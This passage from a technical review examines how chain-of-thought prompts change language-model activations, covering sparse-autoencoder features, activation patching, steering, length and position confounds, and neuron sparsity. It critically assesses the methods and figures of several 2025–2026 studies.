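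In the idealised case they analyse, with λ = 1, the penalty shrinks every component by 0.5 and sets those below 0.5 to zero. A "wait" component of 2 becomes 1.5. Sixteen reasoning components of 0.4 all become zero, although together they form a vector of length 1.6.

Ma and colleagues then inserted a few of the words that most strongly activate each feature into text without reasoning. Across 22 combinations of model, layer and dataset, this activated between 45% and 90% of the supposed reasoning features. For the remaining features they examined, a language model wrote text without reasoning that activated them, and paraphrases of reasoning that did not. No feature passed all the tests. An SAE can describe how activations differ between two prompts, but tests like these are needed before calling a feature a "reasoning" feature.

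### Activation patching

Activation patching tests for a causal effect by moving an activation from one run to another:

1. Run the model on the source prompt, for example CoT, and save the hidden state at a chosen layer and token.
2. Run the model on the target prompt, for example direct, up to the same layer.
3. Replace the hidden state of a chosen token with the saved one.
4. Let the remaining layers finish, and record how the answer or its probability changes.

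Chen and colleagues measure the change in the logarithm of the correct answer's probability. A rise from 10% to 20% gives ln(0.2) − ln(0.1) = 0.69.

Mehrafarin and Konstas patched the state of each CoT token into the last token of the direct prompt and checked the final answer. On Llama 3.1 8B, only 17% of these patches led to a correct answer, averaged over tasks, while the unpatched direct prompt was right 46% of the time. Most patches therefore do not help, and many must turn a correct answer into a wrong one. A correct answer after a patch is weak evidence on questions that the model already answered correctly without one.

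SAEs allow a narrower patch, in which the researcher encodes both hidden states, copies only some feature values from the CoT run, and decodes the result back into a hidden state. Chen and colleagues copied the features that differed most between the prompts and, as a control, features chosen at random. In the 2.8-billion-parameter model, the random features often raised the probability of the correct answer more than the features that differed most. How much a feature differed between prompts was therefore a poor guide to its effect on the answer.

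A control patch should change activations about as much as the patch it is compared with. Usama and Chang replaced activations in the five layers that an instruction had changed most, as measured by CKA, and then in the five it had changed least. In 16 of 17 models, replacing the most-changed layers had the larger effect on how much of the output looked like code. But swapping activations that are nearly the same in both runs can hardly change the output. Random changes of the same size as the first replacement, made in the same five layers, would be a stronger control.

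### Steering

Steering changes activations along a chosen direction v while the model runs:

h ← h + α v

The number α sets the strength. One way to find v is to subtract the activations for one prompt from those for another, as *VERS* (2026) describes in a review of earlier methods. With many examples, a researcher can subtract one average from another. If the average state is (3, 1) under CoT and (1, 2) under direct prompting, then v = (2, −1). Adding half of v to a direct state of (1, 2) gives (2, 1.5).

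*ChainSearch* (2026), a study of directions linked to correct reasoning, also considers the weights of a probe, as well as directions optimised to produce the desired output. The optimised direction is a control. If it works where the others fail, steering is possible and the problem is how the researcher chose the others.

A probe also uses some entries of an activation vector to cancel noise in others, so its weights are not simply the difference between two averages. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained probes to tell CoT states whose patches succeeded from those whose patches failed. On Llama 3.1 8B, the median cosine similarity between a probe's weights and the direction along which the two groups differed was only 0.30.

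Adding a vector can also change the length of a hidden state. To avoid this, for each question, Mehrafarin and Konstas rotated the last state of the direct prompt, without changing its length, toward the average of the successful CoT states or, as a control, the average of the failed ones. The two averages had a cosine similarity of 0.89 on Llama 3.1 8B, yet rotating toward the first raised accuracy from 46% to 80%, while rotating toward the second lowered it to 9%.

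Sorting the states into successes and failures required the correct answers, so the first average may partly contain the answer. The experiment shows that a helpful direction exists for most questions, but not that the model could find it without being given the answer.

### Length and pooling

The length of an answer can change a measure by itself. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Dimensionality of Neural Representations from Finite Samples*, show that a small sample makes the participation ratio too low. If P is the number of samples (here tokens) and Q the number of entries recorded for each, then approximately

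1 / (measured PR) = 1/P + 1/Q + 1 / (true PR)

Suppose the true effective dimension is 50 and each hidden state has 4,096 entries. The measured value would be about 22 for a 40-token draft and about 41 for a 240-token CoT answer. The effective dimension would seem to nearly double even though only the length had changed. These figures are rough because the formula assumes independent samples, and consecutive tokens are not independent. To reduce this bias, a researcher can use Chun and colleagues' corrected estimator or sample the same number of tokens from both answers.

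Answer length may also explain part of the gap that Masoomi and colleagues found between easy and hard problems. Answers to hard problems more often hit the 1,200-token limit, which suggests that they were generally longer. The gap remained after the researchers removed the answers that hit the limit, but they did not compare easy and hard answers of equal length.

Pooling doesn't remove the effect of text length. Ma and colleagues take each feature's maximum over a text to make the score less sensitive to length. But if a feature fires on 1% of tokens at random, it will fire at least once in 33% of 40-token texts and in 91% of 240-token texts. Mean pooling has the opposite weakness, because an average over many tokens varies less than an average over a few. Reporting results for several pooling methods shows whether they depend on the method.

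Filler text of the same length can separate the effect of length from the effect of useful reasoning. *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training* (2026) describes a version of this control. The researchers sorted reasoning texts into ten groups by length, then replaced each text with one from the same group written for a different question. On average, the original answer became less likely in every model they tested, so the content of the reasoning mattered. The same swap works for activations. It keeps the length and style of the reasoning but removes the relevant steps, while a row of dots would remove the style as well.

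### Position, answer format and thresholds

Hidden states also vary with their position in the text. In Mehrafarin and Konstas's experiment, patches from early CoT tokens succeeded more often than patches from late ones, so a probe could have predicted success just by detecting position. As a control, they shuffled the success labels among tokens at the same position and trained new probes. On Llama 3.1 8B, these averaged an AUROC of 0.55, compared with 0.84 for the original probes, so position explains little of the result.

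The state just before an answer also depends on the form of the answer. If one prompt asks for a number and the other for a sentence, the states will differ even when the model has reached the same conclusion, so both prompts should request the same format. The correct answers also need to be balanced. If "yes" is always correct, a probe for correctness can succeed by detecting that the model is about to write "yes". Swapping the two names in half of the questions prevents this.

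A threshold should be justified and tested against other values. Usama and Chang counted a layer as changed if its CKA fell below 0.95. To justify this, they computed CKA between two halves of the data from identical prompts, which gave an average of 0.997 and a standard deviation of 0.003. These figures put the threshold about 16 standard deviations below the average, not the 300 they state, but still far outside normal variation. The ranking of the models also stayed nearly the same for thresholds from 0.90 to 0.99. Sparsity has no such natural baseline for deciding what counts as zero, so a curve over many values of ε is safer than a single number. Measures proposed as signs of reasoning, such as StALT and the small-world index, need the same care.

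### Shared vocabulary and the study of reasoning operations

Two kinds of text usually differ in their words, and a probe that distinguishes them may detect only that difference. *Structured but Silent* (2026) describes probes that predict what capabilities a request calls for. On Llama 3.1 8B, they were right 94% of the time, against 83% for a classifier that only counted words. On requests with misleading wording, the probes' accuracy fell to 60% and the classifier's to 39%. The hidden states contained information beyond vocabulary, but the probes still relied heavily on vocabulary.

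Jeong, Hwang and colleagues (2026), in *Beneath the Surface of Chains-of-Thought*, tested this kind of explanation in more detail by studying whether hidden states reflect the operation that a written reasoning step performs. The eight operations they studied include recalling a formula, deducing a conclusion, doing arithmetic and breaking a problem into parts. Three models, two of them with 7 to 8 billion parameters, solved maths and theorem problems. GPT-5 divided the correct solutions into steps and labelled each step by its operation. On a sample of 84 steps, its label matched the majority of human raters 76% of the time, so the labels contain some errors.

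For each operation, Jeong and colleagues computed the direction from the average hidden state of steps without that label to the average of steps with it. They scored new steps by how far they pointed in that direction. They also trained one kind of classifier on only the words of each step and another on only its position in the solution. The table shows the average AUROC when each step is represented by the mean of its hidden states.

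| Model | Position only | Words only | Hidden states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.708 | 0.854 | 0.895 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.718 | 0.849 | 0.937 |
| Gemma4-31B | 0.751 | 0.802 | 0.899 |

Words alone provide most of the separation, but hidden states improve it in every model. Position in the solution is a weaker cue. When Jeong and colleagues compared only steps from the same fifth of a solution, the Qwen3-8B probe still scored at least 0.916.

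They tested vocabulary in several other ways:

- Misleading words. On steps containing words typical of a different operation, the probe still reached 0.919 on Qwen3-8B and 0.884 on Qwen2.5-7B.
- Matched pairs. They compared each step with one that used similar words for a different operation, and with one that used different words for the same operation. The probe's scores were usually closer for the same operation, but the evidence was clear for only five of the eight. Arithmetic, algebra and recall were the exceptions.
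- Digits. Among 49 steps made up mostly of numbers and symbols, the probe could still pick out arithmetic, with an AUROC of 0.816.
- Identical words. Common words such as "so", "is" and "that" had similar scores in early layers of Qwen3-8B whatever the operation, but different ones in middle layers.

These tests make it unlikely that the probe relies on a few telltale words within a step, but it could still rely on words that came before it. A hidden state can contain information from all the preceding text, while the word-based classifier was given only the step. A classifier that was also given the earlier text would be a fairer comparison.

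Another experiment shows that earlier text has a causal effect on the hidden state. Jeong and colleagues stopped the first token of a step from attending to the 30 tokens before it, and the token's score for the correct operation fell by 0.44 on average. As a control, they repeated the procedure with passages from a *Harry Potter* novel, labelled by functions such as question and response, and found no overall fall. This control is weak because its probe averaged an AUROC of only 0.55 across layers, so there was little signal for the masking to remove. Jeong and colleagues did not test whether changing the operation signal changes the answer.

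Hidden states also indicate a step's type, such as deduction, largely regardless of whether the step is correct. In solutions by Qwen3-8B that ended in a wrong answer, the probe scored 0.955 on steps with factual errors and 0.971 on steps of the same kind without them.

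## How the wording of the instruction shifts activations

The direct effect of an instruction and the effect of the written text meet at the first generation step, when the model has read the whole prompt and picks the first token of its reply.

### How many layers an instruction changes

Usama and Chang measured how far each of 20 system instructions reached into a model by calculating its penetration depth, the share of layers whose CKA with the uninstructed run fell below 0.95. Across their 17 models, penetration depth ranged from 3.6% (one of 28 layers) in Qwen-2.5-1.5B to 68.8% (22 of 32) in OLMo-2-7B. It also differed widely between models of the same size. It was 17.9% in Qwen-2.5-7B and 50.0% in Mistral-7B, so a finding about one 7-billion-parameter model may not hold for another.

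The kind of instruction mattered as much as the model. Across the 14 models of up to 14 billion parameters, persona instructions changed 50% of layers on average and format instructions changed 45%. Safety instructions changed 7%, only slightly more than the 5% for minimal instructions such as "You are an AI." Length does not explain the difference, because the safety instructions were slightly longer than the persona instructions. The Shakespearean actor persona changed 61% of layers, while the kindergarten teacher persona changed 36%. Usama and Chang suggest that the change grows with the distance between the requested style and the model's usual one.

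None of the 20 instructions asked for step-by-step reasoning. If the suggestion is right, a CoD instruction placed before the question should change more layers than a CoT instruction, because most tuned models already explain their working in full sentences and rarely write five-word drafts. The same method could test this prediction.

An instruction can still have an effect when penetration depth is low. CKA subtracts the average hidden state before comparing, so if an instruction added the same vector to every token of the question, CKA would stay at exactly 1. Steering adds a vector this way and can change a reply completely. Across the 17 models, those with greater penetration depth tended to produce more varied replies under the different instructions (a rank correlation of 0.76). But Usama and Chang measured variety by overlap in wording and did not check whether the replies were correct.

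### A feature that starts written reasoning

In *Triggering Chain-of-Thought via Latent Feature Interventions in Large Language Models*, He, Xiong and colleagues (2026) used sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to find out what a chain-of-thought (CoT) instruction changes in six models of 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. They gave each model 1,000 GSM8K training questions under a direct prompt and a CoT prompt, and recorded the SAE features of one layer at the first generation step. They then subtracted each feature's average value under direct prompting from its average under CoT prompting, and kept the features with the largest differences as candidates.

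A large difference alone is weak evidence about reasoning, because the CoT prompt also gave the model a role, listed three steps and fixed the form of the last sentence. He and colleagues therefore steered with each candidate feature separately on training questions and kept the ones that helped. This left one feature for each Llama model, five for each Qwen model and ten for each Gemma model.

The main experiment used the direct prompt and raised the chosen features only at the first generation step. In Llama-3.1-8B, it raised the feature by 15 times its typical size. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on GSM8K and on a BIG-Bench Hard task about the order of three objects, which resembles the question about Ann and Dee.

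| Model | GSM8K, direct | GSM8K, steered | GSM8K, CoT | Ordering, direct | Ordering, steered | Ordering, CoT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 7.9 | 60.6 | 59.7 | 39.6 | 66.4 | 82.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 34.5 | 60.0 | 61.1 | 83.2 | 88.4 | 98.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 8.4 | 74.0 | 78.1 | 59.6 | 65.6 | 50.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 24.5 | 73.3 | 79.3 | 50.8 | 61.6 | 77.2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 18.2 | 70.9 | 92.7 | 86.4 | 95.6 | 95.2 |
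| Llama-3.3-70B | 46.7 | 88.8 | 96.1 | 94.0 | 93.6 | 100.0 |

On GSM8K, steering achieved at least 70% of CoT's improvement in every model. On the ordering task the gains were smaller, and Llama-3.3-70B gained nothing. Llama-3.1-8B averaged 26.1% on GSM8K when steered with randomly chosen features, close to its unsteered 24.5%, so the effect depends on which feature is steered.

The CoT scores of the two Qwen models are probably too low. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, their CoT replies averaged 508 and 510 tokens with very little variation, which suggests a limit of about 512 tokens. Their GSM8K replies averaged 400 and 421 tokens, so many of them probably hit the same limit. Steered Qwen3-0.6B may therefore match only CoT that was often cut off.

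He and colleagues also tried the usual steering vector, the average CoT state minus the average direct state. On GSM8K, it worked almost as well in Llama-3.1-8B (68.4%), did nothing in Qwen3-4B (34.6%) and helped a little in Gemma-3-4B (16.2%). Evidently, the average difference between the states two prompts produce can include a lot that is unrelated to the better answers.

Steering improves accuracy by getting the model to write out its reasoning. Llama-3.1-8B wrote 17 tokens on average under the direct prompt, 83 when steered and 234 under CoT. In one example, steering changed the most likely first token from symbols and numbers such as "16" to "Let", as in "Let's". When He and colleagues raised the single feature at a later step instead, the effect nearly disappeared. Mehrafarin and Konstas changed one hidden state per question and likewise found that the model wrote out steps, but only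 when the question required them.

These results fit a simple account in which the feature influences the choice of the first word and the model then continues from the text already written. One could test this by starting the reply with "Let" without editing the activations. He and colleagues do not report such a test, so it is unclear what the feature contributes beyond the first word.

Their suppression experiment suggests that it may contribute more. They subtracted 25 reasoning-related features from Qwen3-4B during a CoT run, both while the model processed the prompt and while it generated its reply. Accuracy fell from 61.1% to 12.1% on GSM8K and from 98.8% to 62.8% on the ordering task, but the replies stayed about as long as before. However, they did not test subtracting 25 random features, and removing that much from every hidden state might harm any computation. Accuracy on GPQA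 did not fall, but at 18.8% it was already below the 25% expected from guessing.

### Stronger activation without higher accuracy

He and colleagues measured the Llama-3.1-8B feature under several other prompts. Prompts to think carefully, solve the problem carefully or explain the answer all activated the feature, in some cases more strongly than asking for steps. Accuracy was about the same under all of these prompts. They also tried a "pseudo-CoT" prompt, instructing the model to restate the problem step by step, with words like "First" and "Therefore", but not to calculate anything before answering. This prompt activated the feature even less than the direct prompt did. The feature therefore responds to something more specific than a request for steps or for a long reply.

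It also fails to separate right answers from wrong ones under the same prompt. On 200 GSM8K questions, He and colleagues took the feature's highest value in the first 20 generation steps:

| Replies | Average value | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| CoT / direct | 0.10 / 0.01 | 0.14 |
| CoT, correct / wrong | 0.10 / 0.12 | −0.02 |
| Direct, correct / wrong | 0.00 / 0.02 | −0.06 |

Only the first correlation is larger than chance would explain. He and colleagues conclude that the feature indicates a mode of answering and not the quality of the answer. Ranking prompts or replies by this feature would not show which were more accurate.

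The feature is weak even as an indicator of mode. A correlation of 0.14 means that the choice of prompt accounts for about 2% of the variation in the feature. Under CoT its standard deviation was 0.41, four times its average, so it was probably at or near zero in most replies. Yet nearly all of those replies were long enough to contain written reasoning. Artificially raising the feature can start reasoning, but a CoT prompt seems able to start it with little contribution from the feature.

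### Choosing the first words

In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) supplied the first one or two tokens of a base model's reply and let the model continue. When the reply opened with a full stop, a blank line and "Okay", Olmo-3-7B's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 42% to 78%. A version of the model trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers, scored 75%. The prompt was the same in each case and already asked for a step-by-step solution, so the instruction alone had not been enough to get the base model to reason well.

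The best opening differs between models. For Qwen3-4B, it was a new line followed by "To", which raised accuracy from 44% to 66%. For SmolLM3-3B, it was a blank line followed by "The", which raised accuracy from 19% to 51%. None of the openings tested worked for the base version of Llama-3.1-8B, which scored at most 2% with the same prompt.

Longer replies don't explain the gains. With some openings, Olmo-3-7B wrote about twice as much as it did with "Okay" but scored lower than it did with no set opening. When Wang and colleagues cut all replies to the same length, "Okay" scored higher at 1,000 tokens and above. An opening also doesn't help just by being unusual, since a blank line followed by a random token gave scores between 33% and 47%.

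### Which training documents the hidden states resemble

Olmo's training data are public, so Wang and colleagues could compare the model's hidden states during a reply with its hidden states on training documents. They ran the model on 12,738 documents of eight kinds and collected 48,496 states from layer 24. For every eighth token of a reply, they found the ten document states with the highest cosine similarity and counted how many came from each kind of document.

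Each opening moved the states toward a different kind:

| Opening | Kind of document | Accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|
| "Okay" | Synthetic reasoning traces, long solutions written by other models | 77% |
| "To" | Explanatory maths texts | 57% |
| "Answer" | Short questions and answers | 17% |
| "Problem" | Texts about how to approach a problem | 6% |

These scores come from a smaller sample, in which the model scored 42% with no set opening. "Okay" and "To" both improved accuracy, but phrases for checking one's work appeared in 97% of replies after "Okay" and in 5% after "To". After "Problem", the model did badly even though its hidden states resembled those for texts about reasoning. It tended to restate the task and describe a plan, and in one reply it listed the correct steps but never computed the result.

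The resemblance comes partly from shared vocabulary. "Okay" opens 83% of the synthetic reasoning traces in this stage of Olmo's training, so a hidden state at "Okay" will be close to those traces whatever the model does next. At that word, 92% of the nearest document states came from reasoning traces, compared with 59% at the same point without a set opening. About 1,000 tokens later, where the states are more informative, the figures were 71% and 64%, so a small difference remained.

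Inserting "Okay" at different points in the reply shows why the states after the word matter. Accuracy was 69% to 71% when the word began the first or second paragraph, but 23% to 30% when it began the third, fourth, fifth or sixth, below the 38% without any insertion. The word made the hidden states resemble reasoning traces wherever it stood, but the effect lasted only after an early insertion. In the second paragraph, the share of neighbours from reasoning traces rose by 86 percentage points at the word and was still 29 points higher 64 tokens later. In the fourth, it rose by 44 points and was back to normal within 16 tokens. Both insertions caused a large shift at "Okay", so recording only that state would not reveal which one improved accuracy.

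### Asking for another approach or only rewording the question

Once a model is reasoning, the instruction can still influence how it reasons. For the question about Ann and Dee, one prompt could ask the model to put all four people in order first, and another could ask it to link Ann to Dee one comparison at a time. In *Math Reasoning in LLMs is Organized by Approach, Not Topic*, Goudarzi, Zamanifard and colleagues (2026) tested whether asking for a different approach changes activations more than rewording the same request does.

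Goudarzi and colleagues took 50 maths problems and wrote two paraphrases of each, plus 130 prompts that asked for a particular approach. Eight models of 1.5 to 14 billion parameters solved every version. The researchers then ran each finished solution through the model again and recorded the average size of the activations in each part of the network over the reasoning tokens. They also recorded this average multiplied by a measure of how strongly that part's weights influence the model's predictions. A clustering algorithm sorted each model's profiles of these measurements into 5 to 12 groups.

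They set two criteria in advance:

- Shift rate: the share of problems whose approach prompts end up in at least two different clusters. It had to be 0.50 or more.
- Paraphrase invariance: the share of paraphrases that end up in the same cluster as the original wording. It had to be 0.70 or more.

Seven of the eight models met both. Mistral-7B failed the second, as fewer than half of its paraphrases stayed in the original cluster.

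The two criteria are not directly comparable, though. A problem counts as shifted if any two of its approach prompts disagree, and each problem had 2.6 approach prompts on average. Suppose that in Qwen2.5-1.5B an approach prompt were no more likely than a paraphrase to leave the original cluster. Each would stay with a probability of 0.72, and all of a problem's approach prompts would stay with a probability of about 0.72^2.6 = 0.43. Wording alone could then make up to 57% of problems count as shifted. The last column of the table gives this upper limit for each model.

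| Model | Paraphrase invariance | Shift rate | Limit from wording alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.57 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.36 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.48 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.48 | 0.96 | 0.85 |
| Ministral-8B | 0.82 | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.60 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 0.72 | 0.78 | 0.57 |

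Every model exceeds its limit, so the requested approach matters. The evidence is strong for Ministral-8B but weak for Qwen2.5-1.5B, where, with only 50 problems, the difference of 0.07 could be due to chance.

The profiles cover only the tokens that the model wrote. Asking for another approach changes the solution text, and that change could account for the whole shift in activations. Solutions by different approaches probably also differ in length, and Goudarzi and colleagues did not compare solutions of equal length. To check the effect of vocabulary, they clustered solutions from a larger set of 3,800 problems, once by their words and once by their activations. Of the word-based clusters, 82% consisted largely of one topic, such as algebra or probability, compared with 37% of the activation-based clusters. The activations therefore reflect more than which words the model used.

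### A reasoning mode or a familiar style

Researchers have interpreted findings like these in two ways. He et al. think that models have a latent reasoning mechanism, and that a CoT prompt is one of several ways to activate it. Wang et al.'s results suggest instead that the wording leads the model to continue in the style of training documents that began similarly, and that the model reasons because those documents contain reasoning.

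Much of the evidence fits both readings. Under either, we would expect "think carefully" and "explain" to activate the same feature, and raising that feature to produce written steps and better answers. He and colleagues also found that features selected on GPQA improved accuracy on GSM8K and on the ordering task, but either a general mechanism or the style of a worked solution could carry over between tasks in this way. The pseudo-CoT result doesn't distinguish the two readings either, because a restatement without calculation also differs in style.

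The best evidence for the second reading comes from experiments in which Wang and colleagues replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout the data for a late stage of Olmo-3-7B's training, then repeated a shortened version of that stage. With "Chicken" as the opening word, accuracy on MATH-500 was 2.4% after training on the original data and 37.2% after training on the edited data. With "Okay", the edited model reached 38.3%. The hidden states after "Chicken" also changed, with the share of their neighbours that came from reasoning traces rising from 36% to 79%. In ordinary sentences about chickens, the edited model still wrote about a bird or a food.

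"Okay" kept its effect after this edit, probably because the model had learned the association in earlier training. When Wang and colleagues also put "Okay" in front of questions in the data, the model responded to "Okay" by writing a new question, and accuracy fell to 0.2%.

The same kind of edit works on an instruction. Replacing "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in the data raised the score for the instruction "Think duck duck goose" from 6.4% to 16.5%. After the edit, "Think step by step" scored 14.9%. An instruction's effect therefore does not come from its meaning, or at least not entirely. A defender of the first reading could reply that a reasoning mode exists and that training only determines which words switch it on.

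Other results are evidence against a *single* mode, regardless of what switches it on. A word that switched on such a mode should work in the third paragraph as well as in the second, but "Okay" does not. "Okay" and "To" both improve accuracy but lead to different kinds of solution. The features that He and colleagues identified also overlap little between tasks. Of the 25 top candidates for each task, GSM8K shares only about four with the ordering task and five with GPQA, while GPQA and the ordering task share eleven.

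Ma and colleagues found no SAE feature that reliably tracked reasoning in their tests. They warn that raising the activation of a feature that only detects "wait" can make a model write "wait" more often and so change the style of everything after it, even though the feature doesn't represent reasoning. In their small steering study, accuracy hardly changed. The much larger gains that He and colleagues found may come from their extra selection step, which kept only features that had already helped on training questions.

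The suppression experiment is the hardest result to explain by style alone, because accuracy collapsed while the replies stayed long. The evidence would be stronger if He and colleagues had also shown that the replies under suppression still read like ordinary solutions, and that suppressing random features lowers accuracy less.

The second reading is better supported for base models, but it is less certain for the tuned models that most people use. Making the response start with "Okay" added only 1.6 points to the score of the instruction-tuned Olmo-3-7B, which was already 92%, and 7.5 points to that of the tuned Qwen3-4B with its reasoning mode off. Wang and colleagues studied mainly base models, while He and colleagues studied tuned ones, so neither team has tested both the feature and the opening word on the same model.

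## Neuron activity and sparsity under chain-of-thought

A prompt can change how many neurons are active as well as which ones. Two studies that first appeared in 2025 seem to disagree about how chain-of-thought (CoT) affects neuron activity. Yang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *How Chain-of-Thought Works?*, report that it reduces activity on some tasks and increases it on others, while Chen and colleagues report that it makes activations sparser. Both teams found less activity under CoT on GSM8K, the only dataset they shared, but they measured such different things that even this agreement is weak evidence.

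### Active neurons in Llama models

Yang and colleagues tested six models with 2 to 70 billion parameters on nine datasets. Three of the datasets contain maths problems, four test everyday or factual knowledge, and two require tracking symbols. In one of the symbol-tracking datasets, Coin Flip, some people flip a coin and others leave it alone, and the model has to say whether it is still heads up. The layer-by-layer results on neuron activity come from three Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters.

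Both prompts gave the model four solved examples of the kind of question and answer expected, but only the CoT examples included written reasoning.

Yang and colleagues counted a neuron as active for a token if its output after the non-linear function was above zero. They added up the active neurons across all layers for each generated token, then averaged these totals over the reply. On AQuA, a set of multiple-choice maths problems, Llama-3.1-70B averaged about 820,000 active neurons under direct prompting and 790,000 under CoT. The model has 80 layers of 28,672 neurons, or 2.3 million in all, so the active share fell from about 36% to 34%. The averages were generally lower under CoT on the other datasets too.

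Yang and colleagues found the increase only when they counted each layer separately. The largest differences were in the last third of the layers, where CoT reduced activity on open-domain tasks such as GSM8K, in which the model can give any answer. It increased activity there on closed-domain tasks, which have a fixed set of answers, such as AQuA, Coin Flip and judging whether sentences about sport are plausible. On AQuA, the 70-billion-parameter model's total activity still fell, so the decrease in other layers must have been larger than the increase in the later ones.

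They hypothesize that CoT focuses the model on relevant knowledge in open tasks, where the answer could be anything, and leads it to consider every option in closed tasks, where the options are given. One could test this by removing the answer options from AQuA's questions, which would make the same problems open. Yang, Zhao and Li (2024) had earlier reported in *Chain-of-Thought in Large Language Models* that CoT activates more neurons in the final layers, which they took as a sign of more extensive knowledge retrieval. The later results limit that finding to closed tasks.

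Yang and colleagues also found larger differences in larger models, partly because they compared numbers of neurons rather than percentages. A 1% change in one layer is 287 neurons in the 70-billion-parameter model but 82 in the 3-billion-parameter model, which has 8,192 neurons per layer.

CoT can improve accuracy whether later layers become more or less active. On Llama-3.1-8B, it raised accuracy from 18% to 78% on GSM8K, where later layers became less active, and from 46% to 100% on Coin Flip, where they became more active.

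### Different words in the average

A direct reply consists of little more than "The answer is" and the answer, while a CoT reply has several sentences of reasoning before the same phrase, so the two averages cover different words. If each token of the answer phrase activated 820,000 neurons and each token of reasoning 786,000, whatever the prompt, a direct reply of five tokens would average 820,000, and a CoT reply with 35 tokens of reasoning followed by the same five would average about 790,000. These averages match the figures for AQuA, even though CoT has no effect on the activity at any given word in this example.

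Comparing only the tokens in "answer is", which appear in both replies, would remove most of this problem. Yang and colleagues made this comparison for the model's output probabilities but not for its neurons.

The count of active neurons also ignores the size of each neuron's output and records only whether it is positive. Llama's non-linear function, SiLU, gives small negative outputs, down to about −0.28, when its input is negative. A neuron with an output of −0.2 is therefore counted as inactive, while one with an output of 0.001 is counted as active. As a result, the count could fall even if the neurons' total contribution grew.

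Llama models multiply each neuron's output by a second number, a gate mechanism that many recent models use. A neuron can have a large output before this step and contribute almost nothing after it. In *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models*, Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues (2025) set the smallest activations to zero at different points in the feed-forward network and checked how well the model still performed. In Gemma 3 models, they could zero out the largest share of activations after the multiplication. Measured sparsity can therefore depend on whether activations are counted before or after this step.

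### Narrowing the choice of next tokens

Yang and colleagues connect neuron activity to a broader account of CoT, in which the examples provide a template that narrows the choice of next tokens. They first looked at which words the replies shared with the prompt. Words for order and operations, such as "then" and "add", tended to come from the examples, and numbers from the question. The model seems to fill the examples' structure with the details of the new problem.

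They then counted how many replies to GSM8K followed the template. A reply had to use numbers from the question, produce at least one new number and end with "the answer is" and a result. They ran this test with the GSM8K examples and with examples written for other datasets. Across five models, the correlation between the count and accuracy under each prompt ranged from 0.75 to 0.92.

The correlation of 0.75 was not statistically significant, which implies that it was based on about seven prompts at most. Some correlation is also expected because a reply that calculates nothing or never states a result will rarely be correct. Yang and colleagues conclude that CoT works mainly by producing a coherent structure, not through the correctness of each step. But their count doesn't depend on whether the steps are correct, so it can't separate the effect of structure from that of correctness.

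The evidence that CoT narrows the output is stronger. Under CoT, the model gave higher probabilities to the tokens of the answer phrase. Entropy, a measure of uncertainty, was also lower across the answer options. With two options, entropy is 0.69 if both are equally likely and 0.33 if one has a probability of 90%. Correct answers had lower entropy than wrong ones.

The text of the reply can explain this narrowing without a special mechanism. Once a reply contains "20 km/hr × 2.5 hrs = 50 km", only one of the listed distances fits. The narrowing also doesn't seem to depend on using fewer neurons. Yang and colleagues suggest that selective neuron activity may be related to the lower uncertainty, but CoT made the later layers more active on all three tasks where they measured entropy (AQuA, Coin Flip and the sports task).

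### Sparsity in two Pythia models

Chen and colleagues studied two base models trained on the same data, Pythia-70M and Pythia-2.8B. Both have fewer than 3 billion parameters, although the paper calls Pythia-2.8B large. Only the chain-of-thought prompt contained worked examples.

In the hidden states after layer 2, most entries were close to zero under CoT and a few were large, while more entries had moderate or high values under the direct prompt. The difference appeared in both models but was greater in the 2.8-billion-parameter one.

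The model had not written any reasoning at this point. *Is Chain-of-Thought Faithfully Reasoning in Large Language Models?* (Chen, 2025), a thesis that preceded the paper, explains that the sparsity score covers all input tokens. Under CoT, most of those tokens belong to the three worked examples, which were the same for every problem, so the score may mainly reflect the text of the examples. If each example took 70 tokens and the question 60, the prompt would also exceed the 256-token input limit, and the model would lose part of it.

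Chen gives 0.00001 as an example threshold below which an entry counts as inactive, which is very low for a hidden state. If the entries followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1, only about 0.008% would fall below it in magnitude, and sparsity would be close to zero under any prompt. The shift of the whole distribution toward smaller values is the clearer result, but it could simply mean that the hidden-state vectors became shorter. Later layers rescale their input to a standard size before using it, so a uniform reduction would have little effect on what they compute.

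Szatkowski and colleagues use a measure that avoids this problem. They keep the fewest entries that make up a chosen share of the vector's total absolute value, starting with the largest, and define sparsity as the proportion of entries left out. For the vector (0.9, 0.4, 0.05, 0.02) and a share of 90%, the first two entries are enough, so sparsity is 50%. Dividing every entry by five gives the same result. They then find the highest sparsity at which a model keeps 99% of its performance. Running this test with both prompts would show whether a model needs fewer activations under CoT, not just whether more of them are small.

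Even a reliable increase in sparsity might not mean more focused reasoning. *Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (2026) reports that the last hidden state of Qwen2.5-7B became sparser as questions became harder. Difficulty can't explain the difference that Chen and colleagues found, because they used the same problems under both prompts. But the link between sparsity and difficulty makes sparsity a poor sign of how well a model is reasoning.

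### Whether the two studies conflict

| | Yang and colleagues | Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Llama, 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters | Pythia, 70 million and 2.8 billion parameters |
| Direct prompt | Four examples without reasoning | No examples |
| CoT prompt | Four examples with reasoning | Three examples with reasoning |
| What counts as active | A feed-forward neuron with an output above zero | A hidden-state entry larger than a small threshold |
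| Layers | All | Layer 2 |
| Tokens | The reply | The prompt |
| Result on GSM8K | Fewer active | Fewer active |

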